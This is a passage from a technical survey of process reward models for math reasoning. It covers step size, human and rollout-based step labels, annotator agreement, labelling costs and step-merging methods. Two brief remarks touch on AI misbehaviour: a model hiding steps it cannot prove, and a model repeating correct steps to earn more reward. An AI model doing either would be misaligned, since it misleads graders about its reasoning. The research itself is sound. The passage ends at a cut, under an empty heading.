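Uesato and colleagues had less need for a rule about size. They used GSM8K, whose problems need only a few simple calculations, and counted each line of a solution as a step. They had fine-tuned their generator on GSM8K's human-written solutions, so the people who wrote those solutions in effect chose the step size. The training data for their PRM had 1,560 solutions and 9,856 labels, or about six steps per solution.

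Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. The team labelled all steps before the mistake as correct, and the step with the mistake and all later steps as incorrect. There was no middle rating, so a true but useless line counted as correct.

Formatting could also affect a label. In one solution, the model left an empty line before its final answer, and an annotator marked this empty step as the first mistake, although the researchers considered the solution correct.

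The table compares models trained by reinforcement learning on final answers with models fine-tuned on the human solutions. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the team selected one by majority vote or with the help of an ORM or a PRM. Two people checked the reasoning in about 200 selected solutions with correct answers. The last column gives a range, from the share of these solutions that both people rejected to the share that at least one rejected.

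| Trained on | Selected by | Wrong answers (%) | Faulty reasoning, average (%) | Both raters to either rater (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 | 7.9–31.7 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 | 4.8–18.0 |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 | 2.1–22.8 |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 | 0.6–8.3 |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 | 0.5–6.5 |

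The averages again differ much more in faulty reasoning than in wrong answers, but the ranges are very wide. Of every 200 solutions in the last row, both raters rejected about 1, and at least one rater rejected about 13. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% in the last two rows is therefore no evidence that the PRM selected better reasoning than the ORM.

This disagreement remained even though Uesato and colleagues had chosen their annotators carefully. Candidates had to find the first mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and only 21 of 91 passed. The team later discarded the training labels of four of the 21 because those four agreed with other annotators on fewer than 75% of the solutions that two people had labelled.

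### Olympiad proofs

Labeling a step in an olympiad proof takes far longer than half a minute. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 52 annotators labeled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that three leading models of the time wrote for recent olympiad problems. Thirty-five of the annotators had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, and they could all use reference solutions, mathematical software and language models. Grading a solution still took 90 minutes on average, or almost ten minutes per step, and could take up to four hours.

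The models chose the step boundaries by putting each step between tags. Pandit and colleagues then removed solutions with certain defects, such as having only a few long, dense steps. So this dataset also has an upper limit on step size, but the researchers applied it before the annotators saw the solutions.

The *Hard2Verify* instructions differ greatly from those for PRM800K on unexplained reasoning. If a solution claims that a second case follows by an argument similar to the first, the annotator has to check that the argument works for the second case. If it does, the step is correct. An "unfounded logical leap" is still an error, but the annotator should not mark a true step wrong just because it takes a long time to check.

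A missing case leaves no text to mark as wrong, so the instructions assign the error to the step that draws the conclusion. If a solution claims a result for all positive numbers but proves it only for whole numbers, the annotator marks the error at the step that states the result. PRM800K treats omissions similarly. If a solver divides x² + x = 0 by x and answers only x = −1, annotators can still label the division "great", but they label the final answer "bad" because the solver never considered x = 0.

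*How to Use the Grading Tool*, a guide from the Sofia research institute INSAIT for people who grade AI-written proofs, is stricter about gaps. Judges give one verdict per proof, but they still need to know how large a step to accept. Skipping a step that "follows without much reasoning or manual work" loses one point out of seven, and the proof still counts as correct. A proof is incorrect if it leaves out heavy algebra, even if it outlines the method, or if it calls a step trivial when the step is not immediately obvious. The models were instructed not to skip steps, so judges should assume that a model that skips one cannot derive it.

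| | PRM800K | Hard2Verify | INSAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim without its working | Bad if checking needs pencil and paper | Correct if the annotator can confirm it | Incorrect if the missing part is substantial |
| Missing case | Final answer is bad | The conclusion that needs it is incorrect | Small penalty if the case is easy to settle |
| Use of a known theorem | Fine if a quick search finds it | Annotator checks its conditions and use | Fine if a search finds it immediately |

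An expert's solution could do well under the *Hard2Verify* rules and badly under INSAIT's. INSAIT's assumption makes more sense for a model with an incentive to hide what it cannot prove than for an expert who left out routine algebra for the reader's sake.

### Labels after the first error

Instructions also differ on how to label the steps after an error. *Hard2Verify* marks a later step incorrect only if it depends on the error or contains one of its own. The table applies three sets of rules to the 16-step solution for 20!, in which step 3 factors 200,000 incorrectly and steps 4 to 14 do not use that factorization.

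| Steps | PRM800K | Uesato and colleagues | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Neutral | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Negative | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 4 to 14 | No label | Incorrect | Correct |
| 15 and 16 | No label | Incorrect | Incorrect |

The same solution therefore has 1, 14 or 3 wrong steps, depending on the rules. Under the rules that Uesato and colleagues used, an early error causes more steps to be labelled incorrect when the model writes smaller steps. The *Hard2Verify* rules preserve the most information, but annotators have to work out which later steps rely on the incorrect one. Labels under these rules also depend on the step boundaries, because if steps 4 to 16 were a single step, the error in its last part would make the whole step incorrect.

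### How often labellers agree

Two people will sometimes agree by chance, so the share of labels on which they agree can be misleading. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. In the training data of Uesato and colleagues, where most solutions had wrong answers, annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. This estimate of agreement is slightly too high because the team had used the same solutions to remove unreliable annotators.

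For solutions with right answers, annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether all the reasoning was correct, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. Annotators accepted most of these solutions, and two people who each rejected 11% of them at random would agree about 80% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that flaws in solutions with right answers can be subtler than the clear mistakes that usually lead to wrong answers.

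The available figures for olympiad proofs concern whole proofs rather than steps. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges, all former olympiad participants or national finalists, grade 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Two judges graded about a tenth of them and agreed on 90.4%. About 43% of all the proofs were correct, so if the same was true of this sample, kappa was about 0.8.

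From the 90.4%, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², so p ≈ 0.05.

The independence assumption is doubtful because two judges may well miss the same subtle error and agree on the wrong answer. The true error rate would then be higher than 5%. The project's coordinator reviewed disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. But the team had already refined its rules on acceptable omissions in a pilot with about 300 proofs, so this finding does not show that such rules are unimportant.

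Agreement is lower when graders use a finer scale. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 flawed solutions by inserting errors into correct solutions to six olympiad problems. Two experts graded the flawed solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same score in 58% of cases and were within one point of each other in 85%.

These experts had a marking scheme for each problem, and a step can also be defined as the work that earns one point under such a scheme. For a problem about the digits of nᵏ in base 2n, one point goes to finding a formula for each digit. A solver can earn it in one line or in ten, so the step does not depend on the solver's formatting or level of detail. However, someone has to write a scheme for every problem and decide how it applies to unexpected methods.

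Experts can also settle their differences by talking. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded more than 40% of the solutions. They then had to agree through discussion on each solution's general quality band, and on its exact score if it was fully correct or fully incorrect. This probably improves the final grades, but agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of how consistently people would apply the rules on their own.

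Careful review also makes labeling take longer. *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours of work, including three rounds of review, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, a dataset with as many labels as PRM800K would take about 215,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work for one person.

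## Labelling steps by sampling continuations

Rollouts remove the need for a human labeller as long as someone knows the final answer. The number of steps affects both how much compute the labelling takes and how reliable the labels are.

Wang and colleagues labelled the data for MATH-SHEPHERD this way in 2023. A step's soft label is the fraction of its rollouts that succeed, and its hard label is 1 if any succeed and 0 otherwise. They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models and ran eight rollouts from each step, which gave them about 440,000 labelled solutions. A PRM trained on the hard labels chose among 256 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. It picked a right answer 44.5% to 47.0% of the time, depending on which model wrote the solutions, compared with 40.4% to 45.3% for an ORM. It also did better on competition problems than a PRM trained on PRM800K. However,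 Wang and colleagues had about four times as much data, and PRM800K's solutions came from a very different model, so this doesn't show that rollout labels are better than human ones.

The team checked the labels against 160 steps of grade-school solutions that it had labelled by hand. With four rollouts per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. More rollouts made the hard labels less accurate, while the soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. The labels also got much worse when the model that wrote the rollouts was trained without the test problems. Labels for new problems may therefore be less than 86% accurate.

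### What the rollouts cost

Suppose a solution has L tokens in K equal steps, and each rollout is as long as the part of the solution it replaces. A rollout from the end of step i then has L(1 − i/K) tokens. With J rollouts from each step, the total is

J·L·[(K − 1)/K + (K − 2)/K + … + 1/K] = J·L·(K − 1)/2.

The last step needs no rollouts because the solution already has an answer to check. For J = 8 and L = 400, the formula gives:

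| Steps | Rollouts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 6,400 |
| 16 | 120 | 24,000 |
| 32 | 248 | 49,600 |

Halving the step size roughly doubles the compute needed for labelling. AdaptiveStep used fewer rollouts on code because it divided solutions into fewer steps than there were lines. Reasoning models require far more compute. A solution with 15,322 tokens and 66 steps, the average in *Believe Your Model*, would need about four million tokens of rollouts, or 260 times its own length.

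In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) ran eight rollouts per step on 10,000 solutions from MATH-SHEPHERD, with about six steps each. The rollouts generated 90.9 million tokens, or about 9,100 per solution.

### What eight rollouts can show

If a prefix has success probability p, the standard error of k/J is √(p(1 − p)/J). For p = 0.5 and eight rollouts, this is about 0.18, so a soft label of 0.5 could easily have come out as 0.3 or 0.7.

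Judging whether a step helped is harder still, because it means comparing two such estimates. If a step raises the success probability by 0.2, from 0.4 to 0.6, a builder needs about 50 rollouts from each of the two prefixes for the change to be twice its standard error. If the step is divided into four parts that each add 0.05, the builder needs about 800 rollouts per prefix to meet the same standard for each part. The number rises 16-fold because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of rollouts. With four times as many steps to measure, the total is about 64 times as high.

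A PRM trained on soft labels can average out some of this noise, because it sees many similar prefixes and the labels are right on average. Hard labels have an additional problem that more data can't fix. A prefix gets a good label with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴶ, which can be far from p:

| Success probability | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
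| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | Over 99% |
| 25% | 68% | 90% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With eight rollouts, a prefix from which the model succeeds only 10% of the time is labelled good 57% of the time. If the success rate is low because the prefix contains an error that the model occasionally repairs, more rollouts make the prefix more likely to be wrongly labelled good. This probably explains why the hard labels in MATH-SHEPHERD got worse as Wang and colleagues added rollouts.

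Correct steps can also get a zero, and dividing a solution into finer steps makes this more likely to happen at least once. Suppose a correct solution to a hard problem has a success probability of 25% at every boundary before the last step. At each of these boundaries, there is a 10% chance that all eight continuations fail. If the outcomes are independent, at least one correct step gets a zero in 34% of five-step solutions and 79% of 16-step solutions. In practice the success probability usually rises as a correct solution nears its end, so these figures are too high for most solutions, but adding boundaries still makes a zero more likely.

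*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that a good label is less reliable when it is based on fewer successful continuations. For example, exactly one success in eight is about 12 times as likely from a prefix with a 10% success probability as from one with 50%. A builder can therefore prefer solutions whose good labels are based on many successes, which requires no extra sampling because the counts already exist.

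### Searching for the first error

Finding only the first error in a solution doesn't require rollouts from every step. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and runs rollouts from the middle. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, it searches the second half for the error, and if all fail, it searches the first half. It then repeats the process on that half until it locates the error.

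In the 16-step solution for 20!, where the error is in step 3, the search would check steps 8, 4, 2 and 3. If the labels are right, it finds failures at 8 and 4, a success at 2 and failures at 3. That takes 32 rollouts instead of 120. Doubling the number of steps adds only one check, so binary search greatly reduces the extra rollouts that finer steps require.

The saving depends on where the error is. The table gives the tokens needed for a solution of 400 tokens in 16 equal steps, again with eight rollouts per check:

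| First error | Check every step | Check in order, stop at the first zero | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 24,000 | 8,400 | 9,400 |
| Step 14 | 24,000 | 23,800 | 3,400 |

When the first error comes early, checking the steps in order takes slightly less computation than a search that starts in the middle. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) improves on that search by starting where errors usually occur in problems of the same difficulty. The team located the first error in 22,000 wrong solutions and found that its position correlated strongly with the problem's difficulty. In their example, the improved search takes two checks instead of three.

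Binary search is also more sensitive to false labels. Luo and colleagues describe it assuming there are none. Suppose instead that the model has a 10% chance of recovering from any point after the error in step 3, and that steps 1 and 2 are labelled good. Checking the steps in order finds the error 43% of the time, since it needs only eight failures at step 3. Binary search needs eight failures at each of steps 8, 4 and 3, which happens 8% of the time. If a single rollout from step 8 succeeds, the search moves to the second half and never returns to step 3.

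To reduce such mistakes, Luo and colleagues ran 32 rollouts on each problem and dropped the problems that the model always or never solved. They reported a 75-fold gain in efficiency, because the same computation produced 15 million labelled examples instead of 200,000. Binary search can't account for most of this gain, since it only reduces the checks for a 16-step solution from 15 to 4. OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts and searches the incorrect ones for errors. Many of its examples therefore share their opening steps, and a PRM probably learns less from them than it would from the same number of separate solutions.

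OmegaPRM treats any run of tokens as a step. It aims to divide a solution into 16 pieces and stops searching once a piece is shorter than a sixteenth of the average solution. Luo and colleagues suspected that steps need not follow the meaning of the text. Their PRM had a small advantage. With 64 solutions per problem from a Gemini model, a majority vote weighted by its scores solved 69.4% of 500 competition problems, compared with 67.6% when the scores came from a PRM trained on PRM800K and 67.2% for an unweighted vote. The team didn't train another PRM on the same solutions with different boundaries, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring meaning when dividing solutions.

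### Errors located too early or too late

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi et al., 2025) compares rollout labels with human labels to find where the rollout labels are wrong. It uses ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, if any. Four models each ran eight rollouts per step, and the predicted error was the first step with no successful rollouts.

Predictions that came too early were mostly on problems the model rarely solved, where it failed even when continuing from correct steps. Other predictions came too late because a model can repair an error at first but fail once later mistakes build on it. For the stronger Qwen model, these late predictions were concentrated on problems it usually solved. On such problems, wrong predictions were usually close to the right step.

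Ding and colleagues therefore soften the labels near the predicted error. For each of the two steps before it, they divide the success rate of rollouts from that step by the model's success rate on the whole problem and cap the result at 1. If two of eight rollouts succeed on a problem the model solves half the time, the label is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Earlier steps keep their hard labels. To save rollouts, the team runs them only on solutions with wrong answers. It accepts solutions with right answers as fully correct if the model usually solves the problem.

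With a labelling model of 1.5 billion parameters, this took 6% of the usual computation. The team reports that its training method raised the PRM's ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1. But a limit of two steps covers 40% of a five-step solution and 12.5% of a 16-step one, so anyone who changes the step size should probably change the limit too.

Xie and colleagues also correct for rollouts that repair an error, and they update the labels repeatedly to make them less dependent on a single model.

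### Rollouts, a judging model and people

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained PRMs on labels from three sources. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions, split into steps at blank lines, once using rollouts and once using a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge. The third set, labelled by humans, came from PRM800K. The table gives each PRM's F1 score on the four parts of ProcessBench, from easiest to hardest, and its average best-of-8 accuracy on seven other benchmarks. F1 is high only if the PRM both locates errors and accepts correct solutions.

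| Labels from | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average | Best-of-8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Rollouts gave the best labels for grade-school problems and by far the worst for olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on rollouts accepted 41.3% of the correct solutions, compared with 97.1% for the one trained on the judging model's labels. This would happen if correct steps in hard problems often got a zero because the model generating the rollouts couldn't finish the solution.

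Rollouts and the judging model were used to label the same solutions, split into the same steps, so comparing them shows the effect of the labelling method more clearly than comparing either with PRM800K. PRM800K has different solutions and steps, and its labellers followed the 30-second rule, so the human labels may not be the only reason for its advantage. In best-of-8, a plain majority vote was right 66.2% of the time, and none of the three PRMs beat it.

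Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one success in eight to label a step good. The PRM got worse as they raised the requirement. The weakest good labels may be unreliable, but changing them all to bad also mislabels correct steps on hard problems.

Evidence on soft and hard labels is mixed. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels, while Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference. Zhang and colleagues found little difference until they kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the judging model agreed on the first error, after which hard labels were clearly better. The remaining labels mostly reflect whether a step is correct, so a soft label of 0.4 on a correct step would be misleading.

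This filter produced a much better PRM. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on 1.5 million of the original three million solutions scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8. However, how much data survives the filter should depend on step size. If the two methods place an error two lines apart, they agree when both lines are in the same step but disagree when each line is its own step. Someone using fine steps would have to discard more data or allow a small difference between the two locations.

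### Learning how far to trust a count

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, keep the rollouts but change what the PRM learns from them. A standard PRM trained on soft labels treats 8 successes in 16 as if the success probability were exactly 0.5. Their model, BetaPRM, instead predicts a range of plausible success probabilities, described by a mean μ and a concentration κ. The standard deviation of this range is

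σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

For μ = 0.5, a concentration of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.22, and a concentration of 99 gives 0.05. The training loss penalizes BetaPRM most when it predicts a high concentration but is wrong about the number of successes.

On problems with images, Li and colleagues trained both kinds of PRM with four base models and used them to choose among 16 solutions. BetaPRM raised accuracy by 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points on average, partly because the selection rule marked down solutions with many uncertain steps. It detected wrong steps about as well as the other kind of PRM.

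BetaPRM takes the step boundaries in its training data as given and assumes only that every prefix has some success probability. But it doesn't make small steps easier to label. Even with 16 rollouts, the standard error at a success probability of 0.5 is 0.125, much larger than a 0.05 change in that probability.

### Labels from the probability of the answer

Lee and colleagues replace most or all of the rollouts with a measure they call CPMI, for contrastive pointwise mutual information. They ask how much a step changes the probability that a model gives to the right answer A, compared with wrong answers B₁, …, B_M. For a problem q and a step sᵢ, the label before rescaling is

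rᵢ = log[p(A | q, sᵢ)/p(A | q)] − (1/M) Σₘ log[p(Bₘ | q, sᵢ)/p(Bₘ | q)].

Suppose the step "200,000 = 2⁶·5⁵" raises the probability of the correct answer, 40,000, from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers that of the wrong answer 320,000 from 0.1 to 0.05. Using natural logarithms and only this wrong answer, the label is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. A step that changes neither probability gets a label of 0. The model only computes the probabilities of given answers, so it doesn't need to write out a continuation.

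The labels for the opening steps were noisy, so Lee and colleagues also tried a mixed version that uses rollouts for the first step only. They trained 4-billion-parameter PRMs on 80,000 solutions and measured labelling costs on 10,000 of them:

| Labels | Tokens generated (millions) | Labelling time (rollouts = 1) | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 on MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 90.9 | 1.00 | 27.7 | 45.4 |
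| CPMI | 1.6 | 0.16 | 34.6 | 48.2 |
| CPMI, with rollouts for step 1 | 16.4 | 0.30 | 36.8 | 49.4 |

CPMI took less compute and scored higher than the rollout-trained PRM here, but that PRM was a weak baseline. It scored well below the 40.1 that Zhang and colleagues got with more data and a larger model. A method that rewards the change in success probability from one step to the next scored 36.6, though it needed more than twice as many tokens as ordinary rollouts.

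The paper's estimate of the tokens used by the mixed version may also be too low. It effectively assigns a sixth of the rollout tokens to the first of about six steps. But rollouts from the first step are the longest, and for six equal steps they use a third of the tokens by the formula above. The mixed version would then save about two-thirds of the tokens instead of 82%.

CPMI assumes that a useful step immediately makes the right answer more likely. A correct step that only sets up later work may get a low label, and dividing a solution more finely probably produces more such steps. The formula, as Lee and colleagues write it, also compares the problem plus one step with the problem alone, leaving out the earlier steps. Without those, a short step such as "so the exponents add up to 4" means little. The experiments used the steps in MATH-SHEPHERD and didn't vary their size.

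### Labels without an answer key

Rollouts and CPMI both require the correct answer. The method in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) does not. It inserts a plus sign (correct) or a minus sign (incorrect) after each step and uses the probability that a language model assigns to each sign. The score for a first error at step j combines the probabilities of a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step j.

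For example, suppose the probabilities of a plus after three steps are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, each time assuming that all earlier steps got a plus. The possible results are:

| First error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.720 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.072 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.108 |

The method scores several solutions together, so that the earlier ones and their proposed labels serve as examples for the later ones. The team then trains a PRM to propose error positions that get a high joint score. The score could also become very high if every solution in a group was labelled with an error at the same step number, regardless of where the errors were, so the team had to correct for this.

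Gadetsky and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the solutions in PRM800K without their labels. The trained model scored 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8 on the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6 when the original model judged each solution separately. In best-of-8, it was right 60.1% of the time on average over three benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for a PRM trained on the human labels for the same data. The other eight PRMs in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test is weak evidence about which labels are best.

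Like other correctness labels, these need steps that contain complete claims, and they also depend on the number of steps. If the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a plus after every step of a correct solution, the probability of no error is 77% for five steps and 44% for sixteen. Dividing a solution into smaller steps therefore makes an error seem more likely, unless the model is more confident about each step.

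## Merging steps and training at several step sizes

A builder can change the step size after labelling by joining neighbouring steps and giving each joined step one label. A common reason to do this is that models repeat themselves. If a model writes 200,000 = 2⁶·5⁵ three times, the training data contains three good labels for one piece of reasoning. *ENTRA* (2026) found that reasoning models often re-check or restate conclusions they have already reached. *APR* (2026) examined solutions that hit a length limit before giving an answer. In 23.2% of them, the reasoning already contained the right answer, and on average 60.9% of the reasoning in those solutions was redundant.

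### Windows that shrink to a single step

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, merge steps without first looking for repetition. Their method, CFPRM, starts from a solution with labelled steps:

1. Choose a window size C.
2. Divide the solution into windows of C steps and join the steps in each window.
3. Give each joined step the label of its last step.
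4. Reduce C by one and repeat until C = 1, which gives the original steps.
5. Train the PRM on all the samples, from the coarsest to the finest.

The finished PRM scores single steps, so merging affects only the training. In the paper's example, a solution has seven steps, of which steps 4 and 7 are wrong and steps 1 to 3 are correct but repetitive. The table shows the labels for all complete windows:

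| C | Labels |
|---|---|
| 4 | Steps 1–4 bad |
| 3 | Steps 1–3 good, 4–6 good |
| 2 | Steps 1–2 good, 3–4 bad, 5–6 good |
| 1 | Steps 4 and 7 bad, the others good |

For the first row, the paper describes steps 1–4 as a negative sample because step 4 is wrong, but marks the same sample with a plus in its notation. The plus is probably a mistake, since the algorithm gives a negative label.

The example also shows a weakness of fixed windows. At C = 2, the method joins step 3 to the incorrect step 4, although step 3 repeats steps 1 and 2. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that detecting and removing redundant steps would make more sense.

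A window covering the whole solution would make the PRM much like an ORM. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a similar range, in which the learner sees a label only every k steps. CFPRM instead keeps the original labels and adds the merged ones.

Hu and colleagues trained PRMs on PRM800K, using two 7-billion-parameter base models and three *losses* (the error measures that training reduces). Two of the losses, cross-entropy and squared error, compare each score with its label. The third, a ranking loss, trains the PRM to score all correct steps above wrong ones, and later correct steps above earlier correct ones. The table gives accuracy at C = 2, averaged over best-of-8, 16, 32 and 64. GSM-Plus is a set of altered grade-school problems.

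| Base model and loss | GSM-Plus, original (%) | GSM-Plus, CFPRM (%) | MATH500, original (%) | MATH500, CFPRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Qwen, cross-entropy | 67.6 | 68.7 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| General Qwen, squared error | 68.4 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| General Qwen, ranking | 67.5 | 69.1 | 75.3 | 76.4 |
| Mathematics Qwen, cross-entropy | 69.4 | 71.2 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| Mathematics Qwen, squared error | 69.1 | 70.4 | 81.8 | 82.6 |
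| Mathematics Qwen, ranking | 71.3 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 85.0 |

All twelve averages rose, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. Most of the gains are small; one point on MATH500 is five problems. On GSM-Plus, merging lowered the six PRMs' average accuracy by 0.1 points with eight candidate solutions but raised it by 2.5 points with 64.

Larger windows helped less reliably. At C = 4, the PRM trained with the ranking loss did no better than its baseline on GSM-Plus and did worse on MATH500. Hu and colleagues suggest that a large window makes it harder to learn how neighbouring steps depend on each other. Joining eight correct steps into two leaves only one pair to rank instead of 28, but the original steps were still in the training data, so the PRM could have learned from those 28 pairs anyway. The team recommends a window of two or three steps.

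### Merging only pairs

*Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) merges only two steps at a time. Its hierarchical reward model (HRM), first described in 2025, trains on each individual step and each pair of neighbouring steps. The pairs overlap, so a solution with n steps provides n − 1 of them, compared with about n/2 for CFPRM at C = 2. Like CFPRM, the trained HRM scores single steps.

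The team combines PRM800K's three labels by these rules:

| First step | Second step | Merged step |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Positive | Neutral or negative | Negative |
| Neutral or negative | Positive | Positive |
| Neutral or negative | Neutral or negative | Negative |

The first step's label never affects the result, so the table is CFPRM's last-label rule with neutral steps counted as negative. The team says it stopped at pairs because longer groups have too many combinations of labels for clear rules. That is true of rules that use every label, but the last-label rule works for groups of any length.

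The team deliberately counts neutral steps as negative because it sees two in a row as a sign that the solution is making no progress, but this can make correct reasoning look wrong. In the table, for example, the first two steps of the 16-step solution for 20! have a negative label, although neither contains a mistake.

To test HRM, the team had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model propose N versions of each next step and kept the one the reward model scored highest. For comparison, an ORM chose among N complete solutions. All three reward models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on human labels from PRM800K.

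| Reward model | N = 2 (%) | N = 4 (%) | N = 8 (%) | N = 16 (%) | N = 24 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 62.2 | 67.7 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 63.3 |
| PRM | 70.0 | 64.4 | 61.1 | 58.8 | 57.7 |
| HRM | 72.2 | 71.1 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

Every score is a multiple of 1/90, so the test probably had only 90 problems. HRM's lead over the PRM at N = 24 would then be 20 problems, which is too many to attribute to chance in the choice of problems. But much of the lead comes from the PRM getting worse as it had more candidates, so HRM may have beaten an unusually weak baseline.

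In another experiment, the team replaced the human labels with automatic ones, scoring each step by its success rate in a tree of sampled steps. Merging a step with one of its continuations creates a new branch and removes that continuation from the original step, which changes the original step's score. For example, if a step has two continuations that score 1 and 0.5, the step scores 0.75. Merging it with the better one creates a joined step that scores 1 and leaves the original step with 0.5. With five equally weighted continuations, removing one raises the variance of the step's score by 25%. The team considers this noise useful because it might make the reward model more robust.

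Merging took about half an hour on an ordinary processor, whereas building the trees took about 2,457 GPU-hours. On MATH500, HRM did better than the PRM at all ten values of N from 2 to 512, by 4.1 points on average. On GSM8K, it led by only about 0.3 points on average. The team attributes this smaller lead to the fact that a strong model solves most GSM8K problems within three steps, which leaves little for HRM to improve.

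### Which label a merged step should get

Merging is simple when all the steps have the same label. The rules disagree when a solution contains an error and then corrects it, as in this invented solution to the 20! problem:

1. 200,000 = 2·10⁵. (Right)
2. So 200,000 = 2⁵·5⁵. (Wrong)
3. That is only 100,000, so a factor of 2 is missing, and 200,000 = 2⁶·5⁵. (Corrected)
4. 20! has at least ten factors of 2 and exactly four of 5, so the answer is 2⁶·5⁴ = 40,000. (Right)

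The table compares the last-label rule, a rule that requires every part to be right, and HRM's table for pairs:

| Merged steps | Last label | All parts must be right | Pair table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| 2–3 | Good | Bad | Good |
| 3–4 | Good | Good | Good |
| 1–4 | Good | Bad | No rule |

If the labels represent success probability, the last label is the right one for a merged step. The merged step 2–3 ends where step 3 ends, so a model continuing from there sees the same text and has the same chance of reaching 40,000. Merging the steps before running rollouts would have given the same label, apart from sampling noise.

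If the labels represent correctness, the last-label rule can hide an error. It labels steps 2–3 good even though they contain the false statement 200,000 = 2⁵·5⁵. Whether the error is hidden also depends on where the windows start. CFPRM at C = 2 forms the pairs 1–2 and 3–4, so the error still gets a bad label. With one more correct step at the beginning, the error and its correction would be in the same window, and the merged label would be good.

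Requiring every part to be right avoids this problem, but it marks a solution wrong even if the solution fixes its own mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses this rule for reasoning without backtracking and notes that it no longer holds when a later step can correct an earlier one. Gadetsky and colleagues record only the first error, since it may be unclear what correctness means after that. These labels are easy to merge because, with windows of C steps, a first error in step j falls in merged step j/C, rounded up.

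Corrected errors matter in practice because PRMs often handle them badly. Yang and colleagues tested three published PRMs on solutions with right answers. The PRM from *MATH-SHEPHERD* correctly classified 79% of the error-free solutions but only 27% of those with a corrected error. The corresponding figures were 93% and 59% for Skywork's PRM, and 98% and 88% for Qwen's.

HRM's developers say that training on pairs of steps teaches it to recognize corrections. But the human labels they used can contain few corrections, if any, because solutions in the first phase of PRM800K did not continue from steps rated negative. The gains with human labels therefore probably have another cause. For the same reason, last-label merging can hide few errors in PRM800K. It could hide more in datasets like the one Yang and colleagues built, where labelling continues after the first error.

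*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) avoids mixed labels altogether by labelling each step first and then merging neighbouring steps only if their labels match. The four steps above would become three units: step 1, step 2 and steps 3–4. Repeating a correct step doesn't create another unit, so a model can't earn more reward that way during training. But this method requires a label for every small step, and one wrong label in the middle of five correct steps would split them into three units.

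### Step size or more training samples

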